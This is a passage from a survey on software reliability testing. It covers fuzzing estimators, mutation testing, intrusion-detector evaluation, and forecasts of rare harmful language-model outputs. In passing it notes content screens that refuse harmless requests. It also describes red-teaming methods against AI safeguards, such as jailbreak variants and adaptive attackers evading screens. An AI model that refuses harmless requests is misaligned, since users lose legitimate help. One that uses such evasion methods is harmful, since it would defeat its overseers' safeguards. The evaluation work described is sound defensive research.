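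These methods are hard to check on a large program because nobody knows how much of its code an input can reach. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways round this. The first is to generate 100 artificial programs, averaging 100,000 lines each, whose reachable code is known by construction, and see how close twelve estimators come. The second is to run the estimators on 32 real programs and check that their answers stay roughly the same when the inputs are grouped into different batches, such as everything the fuzzer generates in an hour instead of in fifteen minutes. The estimators may fail this check. When Kuznetsov and colleagues used similar estimators in 2024 to predict how many planted faults a set of tests could detect, the answers depended on how they had grouped the tests.

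Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, plan to test whether adaptive bias has become negligible once the number of species seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. The libjpeg-turbo run had not reached that point after a day, with 95 species seen once and 42 seen twice. Both papers describe experiments but report no results, so it remains unclear how far to trust these estimators on large programs.

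### From fuzzers to users

A fuzzer may often hit a bug that no customer would ever meet, and miss one on the sign-in screen. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, July 2026) applies the same formula to reports from people who try a program before its release. If *n* reports of users meeting a defect include *s* defects reported exactly once, the paper takes *s*/*n* as an upper bound on the chance that the next user meets an unreported defect. Nobody has to work out the operational profile, because the users supply inputs in their natural proportions.

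This estimate requires test users who are representative of later users and a record of every encounter with a defect, such as automatic crash reports provide. A public list of bugs is not enough, because people report most defects only once, however many users encounter them. *n* should also include users who met no defect. Otherwise *s*/*n* is the share of failures that would be new, which can be much larger than the share of users affected. In Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas's simulations, every user met a defect, so the two shares were the same.

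Their result is also weaker than "upper bound" suggests, because it holds only on average. In a simulated program with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of samples. With 100 encounters, that share rose to 89%, still short of the 95% that the rule of three offers. They have not tried the method on real software.

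As with the rule of three, testers have to start counting again after a repair. If developers fix a crash that stopped half of all users at the sign-in screen, those users will reach parts of the program they could not reach before, and any defects in those parts.

### Forecasting from the worst cases

A single pass-or-fail trial usually cannot distinguish a model with a one-in-fifty chance of answering a harmful request from one with a one-in-a-million chance, because both will usually refuse. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure that chance, which they call the *elicitation probability* of a query. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so they can often calculate the chance of a particular harmful reply without waiting for the model to produce it.

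They then ask how high the worst elicitation probability will be among, say, 100,000 queries, given the results for 1,000. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maximums, gives a rule for the top end of many distributions. If one query in *n* has an elicitation probability of at least *p*, the rule is

−ln *p* = *C* × *n*⁻ᵏ

where *C* and *k* are constants. This is a power law, and on suitable logarithmic scales it becomes a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

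Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a 1-in-22,000 chance of producing the harmful reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1-in-1,800 chance. If *p* is that chance, −ln *p* is 10 in the first case and 7.5 in the second, so it shrinks by a quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Two more tenfold increases bring it to about 4.2. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore have about a 1-in-68 chance of producing the harmful reply, although no query in the test came close to that.

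Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, and used small samples of these to forecast the worst case in larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case in 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The better method's forecasts were still off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some must have been very far off. It draws a line through only ten scores, and a different sample can tilt that line considerably.

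Most of these tests tracked the probability of one fixed reply, though a model can give the same dangerous information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for telltale keywords. Their forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

The same scores give the chance that a whole deployment produces at least one harmful answer when they are put into the formula for repeated attempts, with a separate probability for each query.

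Forecasts this far ahead depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Eriksson explains that in Corbet's problem, predictions that assume nothing about the rare species can reach only a modest multiple of the original sample. That multiple grows with the logarithm of the sample's size, so collecting ten times as many butterflies raises it only a little. Jones and colleagues checked their curve on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. They expect it to hold beyond that, but real models answer billions of queries, and checking a forecast at that scale would have cost too much.

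Extreme value theory has had mixed results in fuzzing. Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025) used it in *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* to predict the largest difference that secret data could make to a program's workload. A large difference may let an outsider infer the secret from the running time. In one password checker, the largest difference in 3,226 tests was 69 instructions. They forecast a maximum of about 73 for the next 20,000 tests, with a range of 48 to 99, and the actual maximum was 96. Overall, the method beat simpler statistics in 14.3% of cases, tied with them in 64.2%, and did worse in the rest, about a fifth.

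### Attackers who search differently

Like the rule of three, all the estimates above assume that future inputs resemble those already sampled. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, and they warn that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model and that users may put it to new uses. Böhme interprets the Good–Turing figure as an estimate of the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources, and a similar or less efficient fuzzer, finds what the tester missed. It does not cover an attacker with a better tool, or flaws that the tester's fuzzer could never trigger, such as one in a phone app that appears only when the battery runs low.

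A high estimate is still informative when the attacker breaks the condition. If an ordinary search keeps finding new failures, a more capable attacker can run the same search and do at least as well, so the defence is not ready. A low estimate does not show that the defence is ready, because the attacker may know a better way to search.

The forecasts can also help testers decide how to look for attacks. Jones and colleagues used them to choose which of two AI models should write test queries on a fixed budget, one that could write many or a better one that could write fewer. The forecasts picked the right model in 63% of 223 comparisons, against 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

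Jones and colleagues also suggest running the method on live traffic, so that the sample changes as users and attackers change. An operator could then see the highest elicitation probabilities rising before any query succeeds. The operator would get no warning of an attacker who develops the attack elsewhere and succeeds on the first attempt.

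## Mutation testing, which plants faults to measure the tests

A clean test run may mean that a program has no faults, or that the tests would not have caught them. The rule of three cannot distinguish these cases, because it assumes that the test oracle detects every failure. Mutation testing evaluates the tests by planting known faults in the program and counting how many the tests catch.

### One fault at a time

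DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, proposed the method. A tester starts with a program that passes all its tests, makes a copy with one small fault in it, and runs the same tests on the copy. The faulty copy is a *mutant*. If at least one test fails, the tests have caught the mutant, and if they all pass, it has survived. The tester records the result and plants a different fault in a fresh copy. At the end,

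mutation score = mutants caught ÷ mutants that tests could have caught

Software usually makes the mutants by applying fixed rules, called mutation operators, such as "replace *at least* with *more than*" or "delete a statement".

CS SYD's *Announcing Mutation Testing in Haskell* (2026) gives an example from a game in which wizards need to be at level 5 and have 10 units of mana, or magical energy, to cast a fireball. In simplified form, the check is

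```
can_cast(level, mana):
    return level >= 5 and mana >= 10
```

There are three tests. A wizard at level 10 with 50 mana should be able to cast, one at level 10 with no mana should not, and neither should one at level 1 with 10 mana. Here is how those tests do against five possible mutants:

| Planted fault | Result |
|---|---|
| `and` becomes `or` | Caught by the second and third tests |
| The level check disappears | Caught by the third test |
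| The mana check disappears | Caught by the second test |
| `mana >= 10` becomes `mana > 10` | Survives |
| `level >= 5` becomes `level > 5` | Survives |

The mutation score is 3/5, or 60%. A fourth test, which checks that a wizard at level 8 with exactly 10 mana can cast, catches the first survivor and raises the score to 80%. A fifth, at exactly level 5, would raise it to 100%.

Programmers more often measure *line coverage*, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Line coverage would not have exposed either survivor. The function has one working line, so the first test alone gives 100% coverage, but none of the three tests checks the boundary. The mistake would be minor in a game, but in a check on the size of an input it could be a security flaw.

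Some mutants survive because they behave exactly like the original. *Lecture 2*, from a software engineering course, gives the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, *a* and *b*. It returns *a* if *a* < *b* and otherwise returns *b*. Changing < to ≤ affects which variable the function returns only when the two are equal, so the result is always the same. No test can catch this *equivalent mutant*, so it should not count against the tests. But no program can identify every equivalent mutant, and checking them by hand is slow.

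*Mutation Analysis* (Gopinath, Görz and Groce, 2022) cites estimates that 10% to 40% of mutants are equivalent, and a later figure of 23%. This uncertainty makes a raw score hard to interpret. When tests catch 600 of 1,000 mutants, the true score is 67% if 10% of the mutants are equivalent and 100% if 40% are.

### Why small faults might be enough

Real bugs are often larger than a changed symbol, so the method needs two assumptions. The first is that programmers are competent. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues write in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* that a programmer who understands the task but gets the program wrong will still write something "close" to a correct one. The second is the *coupling effect*, which means that tests sensitive enough to catch all simple faults will also catch most complex ones. In the fireball example, the test at exactly 10 mana would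 also expose a bigger mistake, such as subtracting the spell's mana before checking whether the wizard has enough.

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward presented the coupling effect as an empirical principle and saw no hope of proving it. Gopinath and colleagues cite research in which tests that caught all the single faults also caught more than 99% of their combinations. This result is encouraging, but the combinations consisted of the same artificial faults, and programmers may make other kinds of mistakes.

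### Whether mutants stand in for real faults

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied 357 real bugs that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each bug, they compared the tests that had missed it with the same tests plus one that exposed it. If the extra test also caught a mutant that the others had missed, they counted the bug as coupled to a mutant.

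They found such a mutant for 262 of the bugs (73%). Another 32 would have needed stronger or additional mutation operators. For the other 63, about one in six, no obvious operator would have worked. Most of those bugs came from using the wrong algorithm, which a small change to correct code does not imitate.

The 73% figure slightly overstates what mutation testing adds, because some of the extra tests ran lines that no earlier test had run, and line coverage would have revealed those gaps anyway. Of the 258 extra tests that ran no new lines, 59% caught a new mutant.

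*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result from a larger sample at Google. For 1,043 of 1,502 high-priority bugs (about 70%), at least one mutant survived the tests that existed while the bug was present but was caught by a test added with the fix. A developer who had seen that mutant earlier would have had a good hint about what to test. Both studies cover only bugs that someone had found and could reproduce with a test, so the share may be lower among undiscovered bugs.

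Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) found in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* that the correlation between mutation score and real fault detection became weak when they compared test sets of the same size, on nine C and Java programs. Larger sets catch more mutants and more real faults simply because they contain more tests, and Just and colleagues had not allowed for this. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, and the rest mostly added noise to the score.

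Even so, the sets with the highest scores found significantly more real faults than randomly chosen sets of the same size. Raising the score therefore seems to be a good way to improve tests, but the score is a poor predictor of what they will catch. Tests that score 90% would not necessarily catch 90% of real faults.

Google uses mutants in the first way. It shows developers a few surviving mutants in code they have just changed, rather than calculating a score. Petrović and colleagues studied almost 15 million mutants from six years of this practice. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more tests they wrote for it, and the fewer new mutants survived there.

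### Defects that remain after fuzzing

Gopinath and colleagues want researchers to use mutants to evaluate fuzzers as well. Researchers usually rate fuzzers by how much code they reach or how many known bugs they find. Reaching a faulty line does not guarantee that the fault will cause an error or that the fuzzer will detect it. Collections of known bugs are biased because people plant the bugs they can think of, and bugs taken from real programs are the ones that existing tools could find.

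They also argue that surviving mutants give the best available estimate of the defects left after testing. Suppose a program still contains a small fault. One possible mutant reverses that fault and so is the correct program. A test that catches this mutant would have to pass on the faulty program and fail on the correct one, so its expected result would have to be wrong. A careful tester would not write such a test, because working out what the program should do would reveal the fault. The mutant therefore survives as long as the fault does. If the fault is larger, the coupling effect implies that several mutants survive with it.

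A small number of surviving mutants limits how many defects could remain in a program, if the coupling effect holds and no test requires wrong behaviour. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that the number of survivors is also a true ordinal measure of remaining defects, which can rank programs but not give a failure rate. This goes too far, because a correct program with hardly any tests has many survivors and no defects.

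Mutation testing is particularly useful for showing which faults a fuzzer cannot detect. Most fuzzers recognise only crashes and similar errors, but many mutants give a wrong answer without crashing. Running such a fuzzer for longer will never catch those mutants, and a species estimate based on crashes would not show that they were being missed.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. A fuzzer adapts its inputs to the program it is testing, so each mutant needs its own run. At the usual 24 hours per run, 10,000 mutants would take about 27 years of computing time. Gopinath and colleagues suggest first removing the mutants that existing inputs can catch, and planting several independent faults in one copy of the program. When they wrote, they knew of only one published paper that had used mutants to evaluate fuzzing, a short one about Bitcoin's core software.

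### Language models as saboteurs

Fixed rules produce huge numbers of mutants, most of them unrelated to the faults an organisation fears. With a language model, testers can ask for a particular kind of fault. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system that does this for privacy bugs. Given an example of a past bug, a model plants a similar one in a piece of code. If the existing tests miss it, the model checks, in response to a separate prompt, whether the change alters the program's behaviour. The model then writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the mutant.

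In late 2024 Meta ran ACH on 10,795 sections of code from seven platforms, including WhatsApp and Instagram. It generated 9,095 mutants that survived the existing tests. The model classified 4,660 of them as real changes, and ACH generated 571 new tests from these. Nearly half of these tests, 277, did not increase line coverage, so a tool that selected tests only by coverage would have discarded them. Engineers at Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, though they considered only 36% relevant to privacy.

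Equivalent mutants were a bigger problem for ACH than when fixed rules generate the mutants, and a quarter of ACH's mutants were trivially identical to the original code. The model recognised only 47% of equivalent mutants on its own, but 96% with simple preprocessing. With preprocessing, 95% of the mutants it labelled equivalent were equivalent.

Meta has since used mutants to look for bugs in new code before it goes live. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a proposed change, infers what the engineer meant to do, and lists ways the change could go wrong. It plants each of these mistakes in the old code and writes tests to catch them. If a test passes on the old code without the planted mistake but fails on the proposed change, the engineer may have made that mistake.

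In September and October 2025, Becker and colleagues took 41 of these warnings to engineers, who confirmed eight as bugs, including four that would have caused serious failures. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false warning. The method finds serious bugs, but these results don't show how many it misses.

These systems have a weakness that fixed rules avoid. ACH used the same language model to plant the faults and write the tests, so if the model never produces a certain kind of fault, the tests may not check for it either.

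### Planting attacks to test a detector

Testers can measure a detector in the same way, by planting faults or attacks and counting how many it flags. The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge did this when they hid 63 flaws in real software. FAR.AI's leaderboard uses a related method, generating variants of known jailbreaks by rule. PatchBench, a benchmark for automated patching, also uses code mutation.

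*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) directly compared planted and real faults by having 12 AI models review code that describes computer chips. Each model saw a specification and one version of the code, and had to judge whether that version was correct or buggy without running it. Most of the real bugs were mistakes that other language models had made when writing such code.

For 42 designs, Mahmud had both a real bug and a mutant, so the 12 reviewing models made 504 judgements of each kind. They missed the real bug in 28 judgements (5.6%) and the mutant in nine (1.8%). Testing with mutants alone would have underestimated the miss rate by a factor of three. The exact factor is uncertain with only 42 designs, but ten of the 12 models did worse on the real bugs. Mahmud suggests that this is because a mutant changes one visible symbol, while a language model's mistake is in code that the model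 generated to look right.

Faults that people plant by hand may be biased in the opposite direction. Andrews (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, while hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect. A score on planted faults therefore depends heavily on who or what planted them.

It also doesn't measure false alarms. A reviewer that rejects everything catches every planted fault, and some of Mahmud's reviewers came close to that. Across all 114 designs, GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the bugs but rejected 59% of the correct versions. Some detections were also partly luck. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy versions but correctly explained the bug in only 41%.

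Equivalent mutants have a counterpart here. In six of Mahmud's initial 120 designs, the supposedly buggy version worked properly and had failed its test because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half the apparent misses. Anyone who plants attacks has to check that each would have done harm, or the detector will be marked down for correctly ignoring something harmless.

It is less clear how well mutation testing works on detectors that are trained models, as most content screens are. The evidence from Google and others concerns faults in code that people wrote, but a trained model's behaviour comes largely from its data. Ahmed (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, notes that no earlier work had systematically studied whether mutants of deep learning models represent their real faults.

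### Attackers who do not make small mistakes

Mutation testing assumes that faults lie close to correct code because programmers are trying to write correct code. An attacker is not, and a new attack need not be a small variation on an old one. The gaps in the coupling effect also matter more against an attacker. If about one real fault in six has no matching mutant, tests that catch every mutant may still prevent most accidents, but an attacker can concentrate on the kinds of fault that the mutants leave out.

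Petrović and colleagues observe that mutation testing can help show whether programmers have implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the right one. A content screen could similarly catch every variation on the attacks its designers anticipated and still miss an attack they did not anticipate.

*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes an experiment in which several language models planted faults in short programs, both with and without seeing the tests. Without seeing them, the models planted faults that the tests caught between 68% and 87% of the time on one set of problems, depending on the model, and between 54% and 78% on another. More faults went undetected when the models could see the tests. Each model planted only one fault per program under each set of instructions, whereas a determined attacker could keep trying. A score based on faults planted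 without seeing the tests may therefore be too high for a defence whose workings the attacker can study.

As with estimates of undiscovered failures, a bad result is more informative than a good one, because an inventive attacker can use simple methods too. If a defence misses many planted variations on known attacks, and those variations would have worked in practice, the defence is already open to attackers with little skill. Its developers can also use the misses to find specific weaknesses to repair, much as Google's programmers use surviving mutants to decide which tests to write.

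## What the evaluation of intrusion detection taught

Anyone who plants attacks to test a detector also has to supply harmless events to hide them among, and the choice of those events can decide the result. Researchers learned this by testing *intrusion detectors*, which read a computer's logs or network traffic and raise an alarm at signs of an attack. They have been running these tests, and arguing about them, since the 1990s.

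*Misuse detection* compares activity with descriptions, or signatures, of known attacks, much as antivirus software checks files for known viruses. *Anomaly detection* learns what is normal for a user or a network and flags anything unusual, as a bank does when it queries a card payment from a country its customer has never visited. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) compares the two. Signatures catch known attacks promptly but have trouble with new ones, and someone has to keep updating them. Anomaly detectors may catch new attacks, but in the tests that Axelsson reviewed, they raised at least ten times as many false alarms as he thought acceptable.

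### Why most alarms can be false

The *base rate* is the share of all events that are attacks. Axelsson argues that it is usually so low that false alarms limit an intrusion detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do.

He begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 9,999 also test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

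Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any detector. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate (the share of attacks that raise an alarm, or one minus the miss rate) and *f* the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless events that raise one). Then

share of alarms that are real = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Axelsson applies this to an imaginary office with a few dozen computers, which write about a million log records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. If ten records count as one event, the office has 100,000 events a day and two of them are attacks.

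| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real, if the detector catches every attack | Share that are real, if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 95% | 93% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% increases the share of alarms that are real only from 58% to 67%. If the designer reaches 100% by making the detector more sensitive, and false alarms become ten times as common, that share drops to 17%.

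Security staff have to investigate those alarms, and Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false ones they will tolerate. But research on operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. An attack might as well go undetected if nobody investigates the alarm it raises. The same arithmetic applies to disease surveillance and to content screens that refuse harmless requests.

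A low base rate can also make a useless detector look excellent. In Axelsson's example, a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of events correctly.

Some critics objected that his figures depend on what counts as an event. McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, partly agrees. If a reliable filter first removes traffic that cannot contain an attack, the detector has far fewer decisions to make, and a higher false-alarm rate becomes tolerable. But he thinks anyone who sets a target for that rate has to specify the unit being counted. DARPA had asked its researchers for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which means 1,000 false alarms a day if a detector makes a million decisions a day, but only one if it makes a thousand.

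### The curve that trades misses for false alarms

Many detectors give each event a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Axelsson illustrates this trade-off with the rule that anything with a large red nose is a clown, which finds every clown but also flags Rudolph the reindeer. A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, first used by engineers for radar in the Second World War, plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It runs from the point where the detector flags nothing and both rates are zero to the point where it flags everything and both are 100%. Random guessing gives a straight line between these points, and a useful detector's curve lies above that line.

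A miss rate therefore means little unless testers also report the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

Even the full curve can mislead, because it does not show the base rate. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, give the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its curve looks excellent, but if there are 100 harmless events for every attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. They recommend also reporting *precision*, the share of alarms that are real.

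Researchers often reduce the curve to the area beneath it, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. Detectors with similar areas can still differ greatly in the part of the curve that matters. Arp and colleagues compared two programs that look for security flaws in source code, one a neural network and the other a much simpler model. Their areas were 0.984 and 0.986, but at a false-alarm rate of 2.9% the neural network missed 18.2% of the flaws, while the simpler model missed 3.7%.

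### A simulated air base

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the largest early tests of intrusion detectors for DARPA in 1998 and 1999. Using real traffic would have exposed private messages and details of break-ins, so the laboratory simulated an Air Force base. Software generated the everyday traffic, and the organisers inserted attacks into it.

The 1998 evaluation used ten weeks of data containing about 300 attacks. Developers received seven of those weeks with the attacks labelled, to tune their detectors before the test. Axelsson reports detection rates from about 20% to 90%, with a sharp fall on attacks new to the detectors. False alarms did not rise in the same way, and he suspected this was because the background traffic in the test was too similar to the tuning traffic. He had already raised this objection in the first version of his paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications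 for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999).

The second evaluation placed more weight on new attacks. Eight organisations entered 18 systems. They had three weeks of data to prepare with. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*, the first and third weeks contained no attacks, so that anomaly detectors could learn what was normal. The two test weeks contained 201 attacks of 58 types, 40 of them new. At a limit of ten false alarms a day, the best four systems found between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect. *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, by the organisers Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, describes both the background traffic and the attacks as realistic.

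McHugh, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, found no published evidence for this. False alarms come only from harmless traffic, so the laboratory needed to show that its simulated traffic would set off about as many as real traffic does. It had apparently not run even a pilot study. Real networks carry a lot of odd but innocent data, such as garbled packets and sudden floods from badly written software, and he saw no sign that the simulation included any. The simulated traffic also seemed far too light. On the days he checked, the base's traffic averaged between about 9 and 51 kilobits a second, while a university building with about 100 computers averaged around 500.

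The attacks were also a problem. Probes that look for weaknesses are by far the most common kind in practice, but they made up only about a fifth of the attacks in the 1998 evaluation. Nearly all the other attacks targeted a handful of machines, so a developer could have reduced false alarms by ignoring the rest of the base, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so.

McHugh also objected to plotting false alarms per day instead of as a percentage of decisions. The daily number depends on how busy the network is, and the same detectors might raise ten to a hundred times as many false alarms on a faster network. He accepted one result, that the detectors were very poor at finding new attacks, but thought the laboratory could have established this with much less effort.

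### The detector that could not possibly work

McHugh admitted he did not know whether the flaws had affected the results. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, found that they had. They built a detector deliberately too simple to work. It read a single byte, a number from 0 to 255, in the first packet of each incoming connection. It recorded which values appeared during training, then raised an alarm during the test whenever a new one appeared.

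The best version of the detector checked one part of the sender's address. It detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms in total, which would have made it competitive with the best systems in the 1999 evaluation. When Mahoney and Chan mixed in real traffic from a university server, the same detector found none of the 177 attacks.

The simulated traffic had made the attacks easy to spot. In the two attack-free weeks, the base received connections from only 29 outside addresses, and half of these appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic, so an unfamiliar address was a strong sign of an attack. The university server received connections from 24,924 addresses, more than half of which first appeared in the second half of the data, so an unfamiliar address there was not a sign of an attack. One of Mahoney and Chan's earlier detectors had also caught many attacks because a counter in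 the hostile packets was one lower than in ordinary traffic. They think the organisers had generated the attacks and the background traffic on different machines.

More sophisticated detectors had relied on the same clues. Mahoney and Chan tested four of their own designs, allowing each 100 false alarms. The detectors found between 47 and 128 of the 177 attacks in the simulated traffic, but only between 12 and 41 when real traffic was mixed in. The best detector's miss rate rose from 28% to 77%. Mahoney and Chan judged that only 61 of its original 128 detections rested on a feature that could plausibly identify the attack, compared with 27 of its 41 detections in the mixed traffic. Adding real traffic had removed most of the spurious detections, but also many of the sound ones.

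These figures come from one university server, whose traffic contained some real attacks, and judging which detections were plausible was partly subjective. Even so, a detector that reads one byte should not find 45% of the attacks in a sound test.

### Why machine learning struggled

Researchers kept proposing anomaly detectors based on machine learning, but few network operators used them. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding things unlike any of them, and anomaly detection requires the latter. Mistakes also have unusually serious consequences in intrusion detection. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, but each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be disastrous.

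Sommer and Paxson also pointed to a "semantic gap" between an unusual event and an attack. A detector may correctly flag a computer for sending more data than usual, but an operator needs to know whether someone is stealing files or making a backup. Normal traffic varies so much that unusual events happen all the time. Because companies rarely share their traffic, researchers kept testing on old, artificial data.

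Arp and colleagues later checked how common such problems were across computer security. They looked for ten pitfalls in 30 papers that used machine learning, all from the field's four leading conferences over the previous ten years. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. If the reviewers were still unsure, they gave the paper the benefit of the doubt.

Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. In 90%, the data at least partly failed to represent the problem. In 73%, the detector had benefited from information that it would not have in use, for example because the researchers had trained it on data from after the attacks it was supposed to detect. Unsuitable threat models, testing only in the laboratory, and unsuitable measures of performance each appeared in more than half the papers. The papers discussed only 22% of these problems. All 49 authors who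 answered a survey agreed that their own paper might have at least one.

Arp and colleagues then measured how much such faults can change a result. They trained DREBIN, a detector of malicious Android apps, on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores, a mixture researchers can easily create by accident. It missed 3.6% of the malicious apps. When both kinds came from Google's store, it missed 15.4%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones by ten to one. In the first experiment, one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so the detector had partly learned where apps came from.

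Another experiment used recorded traffic from a small network of PCs and smart devices as malicious software spread through it. Kitsune, an intrusion detector made of 13 neural networks, measures 115 features of every packet. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 88% of the malicious traffic. A rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows caught 99.6%, because the infection produced an enormous burst of traffic. Arp and colleagues do not recommend the rule as a defence, but its success shows that the attack was too conspicuous for the test to justify a detector as complicated as Kitsune.

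### Newer data, similar faults

The 1998 DARPA traffic became the basis of a machine-learning competition in 1999, and researchers used the competition's dataset for years. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity later published replacements, including one from 2018 that records ten days of simulated attacks by 50 machines on an organisation with 420 machines and 30 servers. *ST-GAT* (2026), which proposes a new detector, describes this dataset as more realistic than its predecessors but notes that some labels are wrong and that the traffic-processing software introduced artefacts.

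Other popular datasets have similar faults. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) cites a review that collected published figures on three of them and found duplicate records, inconsistent labels, and overlap between the training and test data. A detector can score well on such data by memorising training records. A wider review, *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), concludes that most widely used network datasets have flaws that undermine test results, and that these flaws are associated with poor performance on real networks.

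Some detectors look for intrusions in the history of which programs have accessed which files. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that simple models of this kind match or beat more elaborate ones on many published tests. As with Kitsune, the tests may be too easy to show what the more elaborate models can do.

*CAN We Trust Your Results?* (2026) compared five detectors for the internal networks of cars on seven public datasets and found that their performance varied substantially between datasets. One possible reason is that researchers sometimes record attacks on a laboratory bench or while the car is parked, so a detector might learn to recognise a parked car instead of an attack.

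Base rates also remain far from realistic. In the dataset audited in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026), 20.5% of the 3.6 million recorded connections are attacks. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. By Bayes' rule, 96% of its alarms would be real on this dataset, but only about one in 500 would be real in Axelsson's office.

### Building a fairer test

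A test needs harmless events like those the detector will meet in use. Mahoney and Chan kept the simulated attacks, which they considered mostly sound, and added real background traffic. This takes care, because a detector that can tell the two sources apart may still exploit the simulation's peculiarities. For one detector they had to rewrite addresses in the real traffic, and for others they removed rules about kinds of traffic that only the simulation contained. Arp and colleagues warn against mixing data from incompatible sources at all, as in the Android experiment. Testers can check for unintended clues in the data by including a detector that should fail, like the one that read a single byte. If it does well, the data probably contain such a clue to which events are attacks.

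Testers also need to judge the results at a realistic base rate. They can measure the miss rate on a collection of attacks and the false-alarm rate on harmless events, then use Bayes' rule to combine the two with the base rate. This way, the test does not need to contain attacks in their natural proportion, which would often mean waiting a very long time for each one. Since testers will rarely know the true base rate, they can repeat the calculation for several plausible values. The collection of harmless events has to be large. By the rule of three, it takes about 300,000 harmless events with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000. Testers who look only at how well a detector finds attacks may therefore learn almost nothing about whether its false alarms would be tolerable in use.

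The attacks used to test a detector should come from a different source than those used to train it. If researchers split one collection at random, near-copies of the same attack can end up in both the training and test sets. It is better to train on older attacks and test on later ones, or to hold back whole types of attack for testing, as the organisers did in 1999. Arp and colleagues add that a public test set loses value as people study it and start designing detectors around it, and they recommend testing on newer data as well. The building blocks of FAR.AI's leaderboard came mostly from public sources, so developers could have trained their screens on the same material. A screen that blocked all 1,500 variants might then do worse against jailbreaks that nobody has published.

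## Testing against attackers who adapt to the defence

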